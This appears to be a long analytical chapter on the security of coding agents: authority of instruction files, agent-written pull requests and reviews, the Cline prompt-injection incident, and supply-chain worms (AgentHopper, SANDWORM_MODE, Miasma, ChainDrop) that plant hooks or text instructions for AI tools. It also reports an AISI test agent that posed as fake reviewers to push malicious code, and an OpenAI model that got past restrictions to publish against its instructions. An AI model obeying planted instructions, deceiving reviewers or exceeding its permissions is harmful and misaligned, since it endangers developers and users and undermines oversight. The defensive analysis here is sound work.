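If an agent's judgement of a text is unreliable, it makes sense to limit what the agent may do because of that text. Under the third rule, a repository file can tell the agent which folder to use, how to name a function or how to start the tests. Only the user, or settings the agent can't change, can let the agent delete data, contact a new server or skip a required check.

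The reason for this rule is the harm a mistake can do. A wrong convention means someone has to rename a few files, but a wrong waiver also removes the test that would have revealed the mistake. An instruction that adds an ordinary check is safer to accept from an unknown author because an unnecessary check usually just wastes some time. In session B, the agent would run the migration tests despite the line. If they failed, it would report the failure and let the developer decide, which works even in an unattended run.

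The agent would also interrupt its users more often, and some waivers are legitimate. The opshin team had good reasons to discourage agents from running the full suite, but under this rule agents could question that instruction in every session. A team could move such exceptions into settings, but someone would have to maintain them and keep agents from editing them.

Questions to the user only help if the user reads them. The Model Spec warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could teach people to confirm everything. According to Anthropic, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (Cyber Security News, 2026). This isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but a user who has approved dozens of harmless commands is likely to look less closely at the next one. Milanov and Khlaaf cite research on automation bias, people's tendency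 to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, and doubt that human approval would stop many attacks like theirs.

A waiver is also easy to mistake for a convention. Suppose the agent in session A had instead written "use `npm run test:quick`", and the quick suite leaves out the migration tests. The line looks like an ordinary convention but has the same effect as a waiver. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' experiment, asking agents to follow a project's existing style made them copy more of its security flaws.

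The Friendly Fire attack would also get past a rule based on what the text asks for, because the README recommended an extra check rather than granting permission or waiving a check. To stop it, a rule would have to cover the action itself, running an unfamiliar program, and leave that decision to the harness. Anthropic's split between guidance in CLAUDE.md and enforced settings allows for this, but a project is protected only if someone has written the relevant settings.

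A team can protect the migration tests in a similar way by having the hosting site run them on every pull request and block the merge if they fail. The instruction in AGENTS.md could then save the agent in session B some time, but it couldn't let the faulty change through.

### Weight according to author and reviewer

Under the fourth rule, an agent would give a line in an instruction file more weight if its author was known to understand the subject, as people do with a colleague's advice. A line that the database engineer wrote and a second engineer reviewed would count for more than one that an agent added at the end of an unrelated task. This rule deals directly with laundering, because a guess would keep its low rank after the agent saved it. Anthropic's approval question for imported files already applies a simple version of the rule, giving the user's own files more trust than other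 people's.

The agent would need to know who wrote each line, and Git provides little reliable information about that. The author's name on a commit is text that anyone can set on their own computer. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, but it identifies only a key, and an agent working on a developer's machine may be able to sign with the developer's key. The co-author marks that agents leave on commits are optional and don't show who wrote each line.

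Ordinary maintenance also erases the record of who wrote an instruction. Claude Code's `/import` command copies another agent's instruction file into CLAUDE.md, and Git then attributes the copied lines to whoever commits them. Reformatting a file can have the same effect. An author's name written in the file is also unreliable, because the person or agent adding the line can write any name. The harness or the hosting site would have to record authorship separately from the text and preserve that record through copies and edits.

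Even a perfect record of who wrote each line would not show which lines are correct. Engineers make mistakes, and an agent that has just run a command successfully may know more about it than the person who wrote the old instruction. If agents gave less weight to every line from another agent, they would undervalue some of the best-tested advice in the file.

The record of review may be more useful, since it doesn't matter who typed a line if a competent person checked it. But an approval on GitHub doesn't show that the reviewer checked every line, and the agent may have left the change out of its summary, as Codex did in NVIDIA's test. Some projects also update their dependencies automatically, and Milanov and Khlaaf note that if an agent checks those updates, a developer may never see anything unusual. They add that developers without security training would not recognise the signs of their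 attack even if they looked.

As people review less, a record of human approval becomes weaker evidence that anyone considered the line. In the example, the history would correctly name the colleague who merged the pull request, so an agent in session B that trusted reviewed lines would find the approval and skip the migration tests.

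## Issues, pull requests and review comments written by agents

A line in AGENTS.md reaches other developers only after someone merges it, so a reviewer has a chance to reject it. On most public GitHub projects, however, anyone with an account can open an issue (a post that reports a bug or requests a change) or comment on someone else's without approval. Agents read these posts as part of their work and now write many of them.

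### From issue to merged code

Suppose a user of a spreadsheet library reports that exporting a sheet fails when a column has no name. A maintainer assigns the issue to GitHub's Copilot agent. The agent reads the report and the comments below it, some of which are strangers' guesses about the cause. It adds a check for unnamed columns and opens a pull request. The project's code review agent comments that the check is unnecessary. In response, Copilot deletes the check, commits the change and replies that it has done so. The export fails again, but if no test includes an unnamed column, every test still passes.

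*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which presents a dataset of pull requests by coding agents, reproduces a real exchange of this kind, though with a person as the reviewer. Not every agent can respond to review comments, but agents often start from issues. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) used that dataset to find 13,583 finished Copilot pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. In 57% of them, someone had explicitly assigned an issue to Copilot.

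At several of these steps, no person has to read the text. A project can start an agent whenever an issue appears, so the agent reads the post before any maintainer does. A review agent's comments can go straight to the agent that wrote the code, and some projects merge changes automatically once the tests pass. Since 5 August 2025, Copilot has acted only on comments that mention it by name, so a person usually chooses which ones it acts on. The previous section discussed how much authority instruction files should have, and the same question applies to this text.

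### How many pull requests agents open

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the first version of the AIDev dataset, which contained 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened by 22 June 2025. Codex, then less than two months old, had opened about 90% of them. The second version had 932,791 pull requests by 1 August, and the third had about 2.7 million by November.

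Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, using a different source from AIDev and stricter rules. They required an agent's signature in the text or an account that the vendor controls, which misses unsigned work. They discarded 38% of the candidates, nearly all because only the branch name indicated an agent. AIDev accepts branch names for Codex and Cursor, so it may include some pull requests from branches that people named themselves.

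Li and colleagues compared 7,122 pull requests written by agents with 6,628 written by people, in projects with more than 500 stars, and found that the projects merged a smaller share of the agents' pull requests.

| Author | Merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours |
| Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours |
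| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours |

The figures for Claude Code and Cursor are based on fewer than 150 pull requests each. Copilot's figure is low partly because about 30% of its pull requests were still open when the researchers collected the data. Projects had merged about 54% of its pull requests that had a decision, compared with 83% for people.

Later studies found broadly similar merge rates for agent pull requests. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), projects had merged 61% of 11,048 closed ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged 68.2% of agents' pull requests in the agents' best quarter, compared with about 85% of people's throughout. However, according to the literature review in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), some researchers found that projects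 accept Claude's and Codex's pull requests more often than people's.

Even at the lower rates, agents' text and code enter projects in large quantities, and often quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 391 Java projects, most of them small, in which agents had helped with 18,375 pull requests. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours for these and 9.7 hours for people's, although the agents' changes were larger. A fast merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because pull requests by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under a developer's own account, and that developer may have read the code before it reached GitHub.

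### Who reviews them

This also makes it hard to measure review. In Li and colleagues' 2025 sample, 58.2% of the agents' pull requests and 75.3% of the human ones had no recorded review. Bots reviewed 20.1% of the agents' pull requests, sometimes alongside people, and 10.0% of the human ones.

Other counts depend on what the researchers treated as a review. In AIDev's larger set of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 39.7% had a review or comment from an account other than the author's, but only 24.2% had a formal review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests, and none on 98.2% of those by Codex.

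When discussion takes place, agents write most of it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the same 33,596 pull requests. Among those with review activity, agents were the only reviewers in 58.8% and people in 10.1%, and the counts imply that both took part in the remaining 31%. Agents wrote 71.6% of the 39,122 comments. That total matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, so some may be status messages rather than judgements about the code. The people who take part may not be checking the code independently, since research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that they are often steering the agent.

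Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 pull requests that agents both wrote and reviewed, or 8.8% of the agents' pull requests in their data. The number rose from 97 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. The share is lower than in Li and colleagues' sample, probably because their data covers all public projects, most of which are much less popular, and they counted only reviewers with a recognisable signature. They collected only the agents' reviews, so people may also have reviewed the same pull requests.

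In 84% of these cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. When the products differed, the most common pairing was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, and the median first review from a different product arrived 1.2 minutes after the pull request opened. Li and colleagues worry that a review bot will overlook the mistakes that the same company's coding agent tends to make. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these data, and different products can run on the same model. Sun and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because agents asked to review code they had just written could often identify a flaw in it.

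Projects merged 45.2% of the agents' pull requests reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people, according to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which attributes the gap to noisy feedback from the review agents. Another explanation is that maintainers spend their own time reviewing the changes they already want. The study did not assign reviewers at random, so it can't separate the two explanations.

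### When the reviewer is wrong

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used review agent. Developers rejected 17,500 of the 31,073 comments they responded to (56.3%). Many of the rejected comments were not mistakes. In 23.7% of rejections, the developer had deliberately chosen the simpler or slower code. In 18.3%, the disagreement was about personal preference, and in 10.0%, the suggestion went beyond the purpose of the pull request. Other reasons included false alarms.

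*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' replies to review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. It found 114 discussions in which the developer accepted the feedback, 112 in which the developer defended a deliberate design decision, and 67 in which the suggestion was incorrect. In one of the incorrect suggestions, the agent warned that the change had removed setup steps for Java and would break the build. The developer replied that those steps had never existed.

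That developer knew the project's history. An agent that received the same comment could check the history in Git, but it might just add the steps. Developers in the CodeRabbit data declined the suggested change in more than half the cases, and an agent that accepted every comment would make all of those changes. If a comment was wrong, a later agent could imitate the resulting code without seeing the comment.

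No study appears to have directly measured how often coding agents accept wrong review comments. The nearest work is *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), which studies agents that keep modifying code when no change is needed. It connects this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users and even abandon correct answers when a user objects. Each unnecessary edit can look reasonable on its own, and the usual benchmarks give agents credit for solving a problem but not for leaving sound code alone.

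For a fairly simple direct test, researchers could add a mistaken comment to each of a set of correct pull requests and count how often the agent's revision breaks something. They could vary whether the comment appears to come from a person or a bot, and whether the agent can run a test that would disprove it. The existing evidence on sycophancy suggests a problem, but most of it concerns answers in conversation.

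### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their code editor or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job that started Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue. Claude Code was supposed to triage the issue by analysing it and giving a first response. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered a weakness in this setup, describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline's own report, *Post-mortem* by Saoud Rizwan (2026), gives a matching account.

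The job inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt. Any GitHub user could therefore put an instruction in a title, and the agent had permission to run commands. Khan tried this in a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the planted instruction in every attempt.

The triage job could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the triage job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them. The nightly job held the access tokens for publishing Cline. Cline required a maintainer's approval for its normal releases, but the nightly tokens could publish those too. The attack did not require a pull request, so code review could not have stopped it.

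Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes. It also replaced its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The new version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Nothing else in the package had changed except the version number. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. It found no unauthorised version of its editor extensions.

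The token was certainly stolen and misused, and the attacker probably got in through the issue, but neither Khan nor Rizwan confirms that route. Khan had seen signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, including traces that matched a tool he had published. He called the triage agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done through the issue title, without stating that this attacker did so. The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* does attribute the theft to an account called "glthub-actions", which it says exploited the triage agent.

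Rizwan calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", because anyone could run commands in the job. Cline now intends to make any future automation of this kind read-only, with no ability to run commands, and has stopped using the shared cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. These changes limit the damage better than trying to make the model recognise bad titles. A read-only agent could still write a misleading summary for the next reader, but it could not use an issue to reach the release process.

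### Fake reviewers for a malicious pull request

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had been writing to real projects. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

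In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. According to extracts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published from AISI's technical report, the agent appears to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It opened a pull request that claimed to fix a crash, then created a second GitHub account and posed as another person to endorse the change. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names.

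Some of the text was meant for other agents. An issue that looked like a bug report contained an instruction for any coding agent that processed it. The agent also left a fake bot message telling the next agent that the pull request was already approved and only needed merging.

A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The first account denied this, the second claimed to have checked the code, and the first thanked it for verifying the code independently. A human maintainer refused to approve the pull request. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The attempt caused no known harm, though the agent briefly had access to the environment where the member of the public tested the code.

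The fake endorsement would have been more dangerous in a project that relied on an agent to decide when a change was ready. Such an agent would have found an approving reviewer and a notice of approval, both written by the author. AISI found no sign that an outside agent acted on this text. In the tests, however, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate on the challenge, with directions to accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

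AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI can't tell how far the agents understood that the people were real. The case shows that such behaviour is possible, but the 19 actions are a poor guide to how common it is, because most of them came from a single line of activity by one agent. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

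### A pull request that should have stayed private

An agent can also publish text against its user's wishes without hostile intent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model built to work for long periods worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step.

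OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The NanoGPT project instructs participants to submit results as a pull request, and the model followed those instructions instead. Over about an hour, it also got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. The project's instructions were legitimate and nobody had planted them, but under OpenAI's Model Spec the user's instruction should have taken priority.

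OpenAI doesn't explain why the model chose the project's instructions. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which may have contributed, and that training them on this helped. The company closed the pull request quickly. After this and other incidents, it paused internal access to the model, then restored limited access with a monitor that examines the whole session and can stop it.

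Other participants had seen the idea before the pull request was closed, and six later record submissions cite it. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the contest. The agent had found the pull request, built on the method and credited the source. One company's agent thus influenced another's through a pull request that the first agent was never supposed to write. The method was useful and accurately credited, so the other participants had no reason to stop it from spreading.

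## Worms that write to repositories and agent settings

A worm is malware that makes each computer it infects pass it on, whereas a poisoned rules file travels only when people copy it.

A worm that spreads through repositories has to run on each new computer and have permission to write to a place that other developers download from. A coding agent can start the worm when the model follows an instruction or when the harness runs a command from a settings file. The permission usually comes from credentials, the keys and tokens that let a developer's programs publish packages or change repositories.

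In 2025, a researcher demonstrated a worm that depended on models following instructions in text. The worms that attackers released in 2026 spread mainly with stolen credentials, and when they used coding agents, they mostly relied on the harness.

### AgentHopper

*AgentHopper* was the last post in a month-long series on flaws in AI tools that the security blog Embrace The Red published in August 2025. For a few weeks, several coding agents had flaws that let a planted instruction run any command on the developer's computer. The blog's author wondered whether a single text could exploit all these agents and spread like an old-fashioned computer virus.

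The cycle begins when a developer's agent reads the planted instruction in a repository and follows it, downloading and running a program. The program looks for other Git repositories on the computer, writes the instruction at the top of a file in each one, commits the change and pushes it to GitHub. Later, a second developer downloads one of these repositories and asks a different company's agent to work on it. That agent reads the instruction and runs the program, which infects the second developer's repositories.

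The instruction contained separate steps for each of four products, and the model had to pick the ones that applied to it. Steps written for one product would have failed in the others because their flaws differed. In GitHub Copilot and AWS Kiro, the agent could edit its own settings to allow commands without the user's approval. In Amp, it could add a fake tool to the configuration file. In Amazon Q Developer, it could use a command for finding files to start another program.

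AgentHopper needed a model to obey text only once per hop, because an ordinary program did the searching, copying and pushing. A worm made only of text would need the model to do those steps too, and a mistake at any of them would stop the worm.

The vendors had fixed all four flaws by the time the post appeared. The author added a safety switch that asked for approval before changing each repository, and published no success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that one text could work across products, but weak evidence about how far it would have spread among strangers. The author recommends putting a passphrase on the keys used for pushing changes and turning on branch protection, GitHub rules that can block direct changes to important branches. Either could stop the copying even after a model had followed the text's instructions.

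### SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a worm in at least 19 npm packages and named it SANDWORM_MODE after switches in its code. The attackers gave the packages names that developers might type or choose by mistake. Three imitated Claude Code, according to Socket's report, which k-reel's *SANDWORM_MODE* reproduces. The packages worked like the software they imitated, so a developer might not notice anything wrong.

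The worm sent any cryptocurrency keys to the attackers almost immediately. It waited 48 to 96 hours before running its main part, except on automated build machines, where it started at once. Socket thinks the delay was meant to outlast the isolated environments where security companies test suspicious packages.

One component of the worm targeted AI assistants. Many harnesses can connect to tool servers, programs that offer the model extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The harness puts each tool's description, which explains when to use it, into the model's context. The worm installed its own server and registered it in the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offered three tools with harmless-sounding names. Their descriptions instructed the model to collect keys and passwords, pass them to the tool and hide this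 from the user.

The harness would start this server automatically, but the theft would happen only if the model followed the descriptions. The security companies Endor Labs and CrowdStrike also found the server in the malware. Socket's analysis covers what the server was set up to request, but not how often assistants complied. Other parts of the worm collected tokens and passwords directly, so the attackers could get much of the same material without an assistant.

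The worm spread without using a model. With a stolen npm token, it listed the packages the victim could publish, starting with the most downloaded, and released an infected version of each. It stopped if npm required two-factor authentication. With a stolen GitHub token, it added an infected package to the dependencies of the victim's projects. If branch protection blocked this change, it opened a pull request with a routine-looking title about a version update and tried to merge it automatically. If neither kind of token worked, it tried the victim's SSH keys, which also give access to GitHub.

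The worm also left Git hooks, which are commands that Git runs at set events. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* explains that the worm installed them in the template Git uses for new repositories, so that every repository the developer later created or cloned on that machine would include them.

It is unclear how far the worm spread. All 19 packages came from two publisher accounts, so the number measures what the attackers released. Several of the worm's features were switched off, and Socket considers it a test version. npm removed the packages, GitHub removed the attackers' infrastructure on its platform, and Cloudflare shut down the servers that received the stolen data.

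### Mini Shai-Hulud

SANDWORM_MODE imitated Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the original worm stole an npm token, found every package it could publish with that token and released infected versions. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a new series of attacks in 2026, which it called Mini Shai-Hulud.

On 30 April, Upwind (2026) detected an infected version of the official package for connecting JavaScript programs to Intercom, a customer-service product. npm withdrew that version, but the worm had already left infected branches on GitHub and added hooks for Claude Code and Microsoft's VS Code editor to copied repositories.

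A larger attack began on 11 May with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Akamai reports that someone opened a pull request that started an automated job, which placed the attackers' files in a shared cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release job loaded the files from the cache and ran the attackers' code without any agent reading it. Cline's publishing system had a similar weakness, but attackers could exploit it through an agent that read issue titles.

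The attack infected 84 versions of 42 TanStack packages. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), it also reached packages from UiPath, Mistral AI, OpenSearch and Guardrails AI. Aikido Security, Endor Labs, SafeDep, Socket, StepSecurity and Snyk published analyses.

TanStack said that nobody had stolen an npm token, which is true of the long-lived tokens that developers store. But the malware took a temporary identity token from the build machine's memory and exchanged it for permission to publish, so the worm still spread with its victims' credentials. Because the release came from TanStack's real build system, it carried a valid certificate of origin. A researcher at StepSecurity called this the first documented npm worm to produce such certificates. The certificates correctly identified the system that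 built the packages, but they did not guarantee that the packages were safe.

On each developer's computer, the worm added a session-start hook to Claude Code and an automatic task to VS Code. According to Tenable, it searched the user's home directory for settings files belonging to known AI tools, found the list of commands to run at the start of a session, and added one that launched a copy of itself. The harness then ran the worm at the start of every session, even after the developer had uninstalled the infected package.

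The model had no part in this decision. Training it to refuse malicious instructions would not have helped, because the command wasn't in the text it received. The trust dialog would not have helped much either, because the worm was already running with the developer's permissions when it edited the settings.

On 12 May, someone made the worm's code public, so other attackers could use it. A week later, another attack infected 639 versions of 323 packages connected with AntV, a set of charting tools, and used the same kinds of hooks and tasks, according to the blog Hive Security (2026).

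### Miasma

Hooks in a home directory help a worm persist on that computer. If the worm commits hooks to a repository, they help it spread, because everyone who downloads the repository receives them.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes two attacks by the Miasma worm on 3 June 2026. One infected more than 286 versions of 57 npm packages. The other changed GitHub repositories directly, so the worm could infect a developer who had not installed any package.

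In one maintainer's project, mantine-datatable, the malicious commit claimed to update dependencies. It added the malware and five ways of starting it.

| Tool | What the attackers changed | What starts the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Settings file | The harness, when a session begins |
| Gemini CLI | Settings file | The harness, when a session begins |
| Cursor | Rules file | The model, if it follows the rule |
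| VS Code | Task file | The editor, when someone opens the folder |
| npm | Test command | Anyone or anything that runs the project's tests |

The attackers used a text rule for Cursor, although SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) lists Cursor among the tools whose configuration files can contain a shell command. The rule described running the file as a necessary setup step, similar to the wording that worked best in Liu and colleagues' tests of poisoned rules files. Cursor's agent carried out most of the planted commands in those tests, but nobody has published how often the Miasma rule worked.

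The changed test command is a middle case between an agent obeying text and a hook running automatically. An agent that runs the tests as part of its normal work starts the malware without following any instruction from the attacker. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, running the tests was the riskiest of four tasks, which suggests that this route could be effective.

SafeDep first wrote that opening the project in VS Code or starting Claude Code would run the malware "with no further interaction". It later partly corrected this, noting that most of these tools first show a one-time trust prompt, which it says developers accept without reading. Mindgard found that changed settings in an already trusted project may load without another prompt.

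SafeDep found 123 repositories with the malicious hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. This is a minimum, since GitHub's code search covers only the main branches of the projects it has indexed. In one of Microsoft's Azure projects, the attackers used a contributor's stolen token and backdated the commit to 2020 to attract less attention.

The same commit reached five of the mantine-datatable maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, which suggests that a script made the changes. About 25 seconds before the first commit, the attackers had created a public repository for stolen data. SafeDep thinks the attackers probably used a stolen token but couldn't confirm how they first got in.

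*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes Hades, a successor that used the same method. With one stolen GitHub token, Hades could add settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository the victim could change. It reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June.

Miasma returned on 14 July in four packages from AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) summarises the findings of the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security. The malware ran when a program loaded one of the packages, so disabling npm's installation scripts would not have stopped it. It could publish infected packages to the public libraries for JavaScript, Python and Rust, and it rewrote settings for the same four coding tools. As with TanStack, the infected versions came from the project's own release system and carried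 valid certificates.

Someone also released Miasma's source code. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes a toolkit whose functions include attacking package libraries, GitHub's automated jobs and SSH connections, as well as changing the settings of AI coding tools.

### ChainDrop and the attacks that followed

On 4 August 2026, attackers infected packages by the maintainer of keyv, a widely used library for storing data. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the worm, ChainDrop, soon reached more than 400 npm packages. It started during installation and through a Claude Code session hook and a VS Code task. When it stole the right kind of GitHub token, it added the hook and the task to as many as 50 branches in each repository it could reach.

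Its commits listed "claude" as the author and were labeled as configuration updates. Mini Shai-Hulud had used a similar false identity when it uploaded stolen data. Such a commit would look routine in a project where Claude Code often makes changes. Counts of agent activity based on commit authors would wrongly include it, and they would also miss agent commits that don't name the agent as author.

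Elastic put the affected packages' combined downloads at more than 1.3 billion a month, and *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a higher figure. These figures count the usual downloads of all versions, many of them automatic, so they don't measure infections. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories that matched its method of uploading stolen data. Unit 42 can see only some of the computers that might be infected, so the true number of infected environments is probably much higher than 10, but nobody has shown that it is close to the download counts.

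Quick detection can limit the damage. On 8 October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) linked the ChainDrop attacks to an infected package from Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers found the infected package about 11 minutes after it was published, and that the package averages about 12,000 downloads a week. At that rate, it would normally be downloaded about 13 times in 11 minutes.

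Malware in repositories can stay hidden for longer when code search doesn't index it. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) describes testmetest, which spread through npm packages in October and used the automatic execution features of AI coding assistants. Its malicious files were more than 12 MB each, too large for GitHub's code search to index. SafeDep at first found it only in accounts that the attackers seemed to control. JFrog, another security company, then found 42 infected repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July.

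### Models, harnesses and stolen credentials

These reports support the view that the worms spread through stolen credentials. SANDWORM_MODE, Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, ChainDrop and IronWorm all used their victims' publishing rights. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) found that IronWorm added itself to victims' repositories and published itself through their release systems. Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) describes the same cycle in the Mini Shai-Hulud, ChainDrop and Tensorlake attacks: install a package, steal credentials and publish more infected packages.

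The agent harness played a smaller role than the reports' headlines suggest. Most infected packages could run their code when they were installed or when a program loaded them, even on computers with no coding agent. Agent settings gave the worms another way to start and helped them survive the package's removal. These settings mattered most in the June attacks on repositories, where the target often had no infected package to install.

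In November, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to change 8,093 repositories, according to iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). SafeDep found the malicious code in GitHub's automated jobs in 7,309 cases and in npm installation scripts in 771. The campaign changed far more repositories than SafeDep had found in the June attack, without needing coding agents' settings.

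At least one piece of malware did include instructions for models to help it spread. OSV's *MAL-2026-4281* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes code that writes CLAUDE.md and Cursor rules files into every project it finds. The text in these files resembles a company security policy and tells coding assistants to run the malware and pass it on through issues, pull requests and documentation. The entry contains no evidence that a model complied. The malware also installs Git hooks, which don't depend on a model's cooperation.

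A hook is more reliable than a request to the model, and the difference can decide whether a worm's spread accelerates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stolen credentials give a worm access to 20 repositories, and that each has a 10% chance of being opened by another developer with useful credentials before anyone cleans it up. If opening the repository always starts the worm, each infection leads to two more on average, and one infection produces 32 new ones at the fifth hop. If the worm depends on a model that follows the request half the time, each infection leads to only one more on average, and the number of new infections per hop stays constant. An attacker could compensate for the lower success rate by reaching more repositories.

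Reports may also miss more spread through text than through commands. Security companies have long experience of finding malicious code, and a hook that launches an unfamiliar program is easy to recognise. An instruction in ordinary English may go unnoticed for longer, especially if each model rewords it. Still, if a worm had infected hundreds of projects through text, some developers would probably have complained about unexpected changes.

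### The "coordination protocol" claim

Mycel Network says in *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus* that it found a worm made only of text in a GitHub repository that presents itself as a protocol for coordinating coding agents across sessions. According to the group, one file instructs any agent that creates another agent system, such as a prompt, configuration or framework, to include the same text in it. A counter increases with each copy, and the text includes an instruction to stop after three generations. The file also links to a nonexistent parent project under Anthropic's name.

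Nobody seems to have independently confirmed the account. Even if Mycel's description of the file is accurate, it doesn't show that any agent has followed the instruction. The repository had 10 stars and one fork, and the article gives no example of the text reaching another project. The article compares the three-generation limit to a safety measure that depends entirely on the model's obedience, but the copying depends entirely on that too.

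Mycel also claims that an agent that reads the repository will put the instruction into all the code it writes from then on. But the quoted instruction applies only to new agent systems, which most developers rarely ask for. The agent would also lose the text when the session ended, unless it had saved a copy in a file or memory note that later sessions read. The next section describes experiments that tested whether agents adopt and pass on ideas through shared files.

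## Experiments on agents passing ideas on through shared files

The text that Mycel describes would spread only if agents adopted its instruction, passed it on, and kept doing so in later sessions. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested all three steps in *Mind Viruses*. They call an idea or goal a mind virus if the agents that adopt it spread it to others. The idea may be harmless, such as a love of whales, or it may include an order to delete files. Most of their mind viruses spread when one agent persuaded the next in ordinary messages, and needed no stolen credentials or copying program.

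### Six agents on one coding project

In the first experiment, six agents shared a folder and a coding project. Five of them took tasks from a queue, wrote and ran code, and could message each other. Each of the five also had a private MEMORY.md file for notes. The sixth agent had a system prompt that gave it an idea and a drive to spread it, and it could only send direct messages. Every agent ran for 30 turns.

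It is hard to guess which prompts will spread well, so the researchers evolved them. In each round, a language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variations on a set of prompts, the researchers tried each one in four runs, and the best became the starting point for the next round. They usually ran nine rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 never took up a harmful idea during this process, so they evolved the harmful prompts only on Gemini 3 Flash.

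The harmless ideas were concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems. The harmful ones were the supremacy of one country (China, Germany or the United States) and the supremacy of AI over people.

At the end, the harness warned the five working agents that their contexts were about to disappear and gave them one turn to save what was important to them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold the seeded agent's whale story scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to add something of its own, such as a plan for protecting whales. This standard makes false positives less likely but misses any agent that adopted an idea without writing it down.

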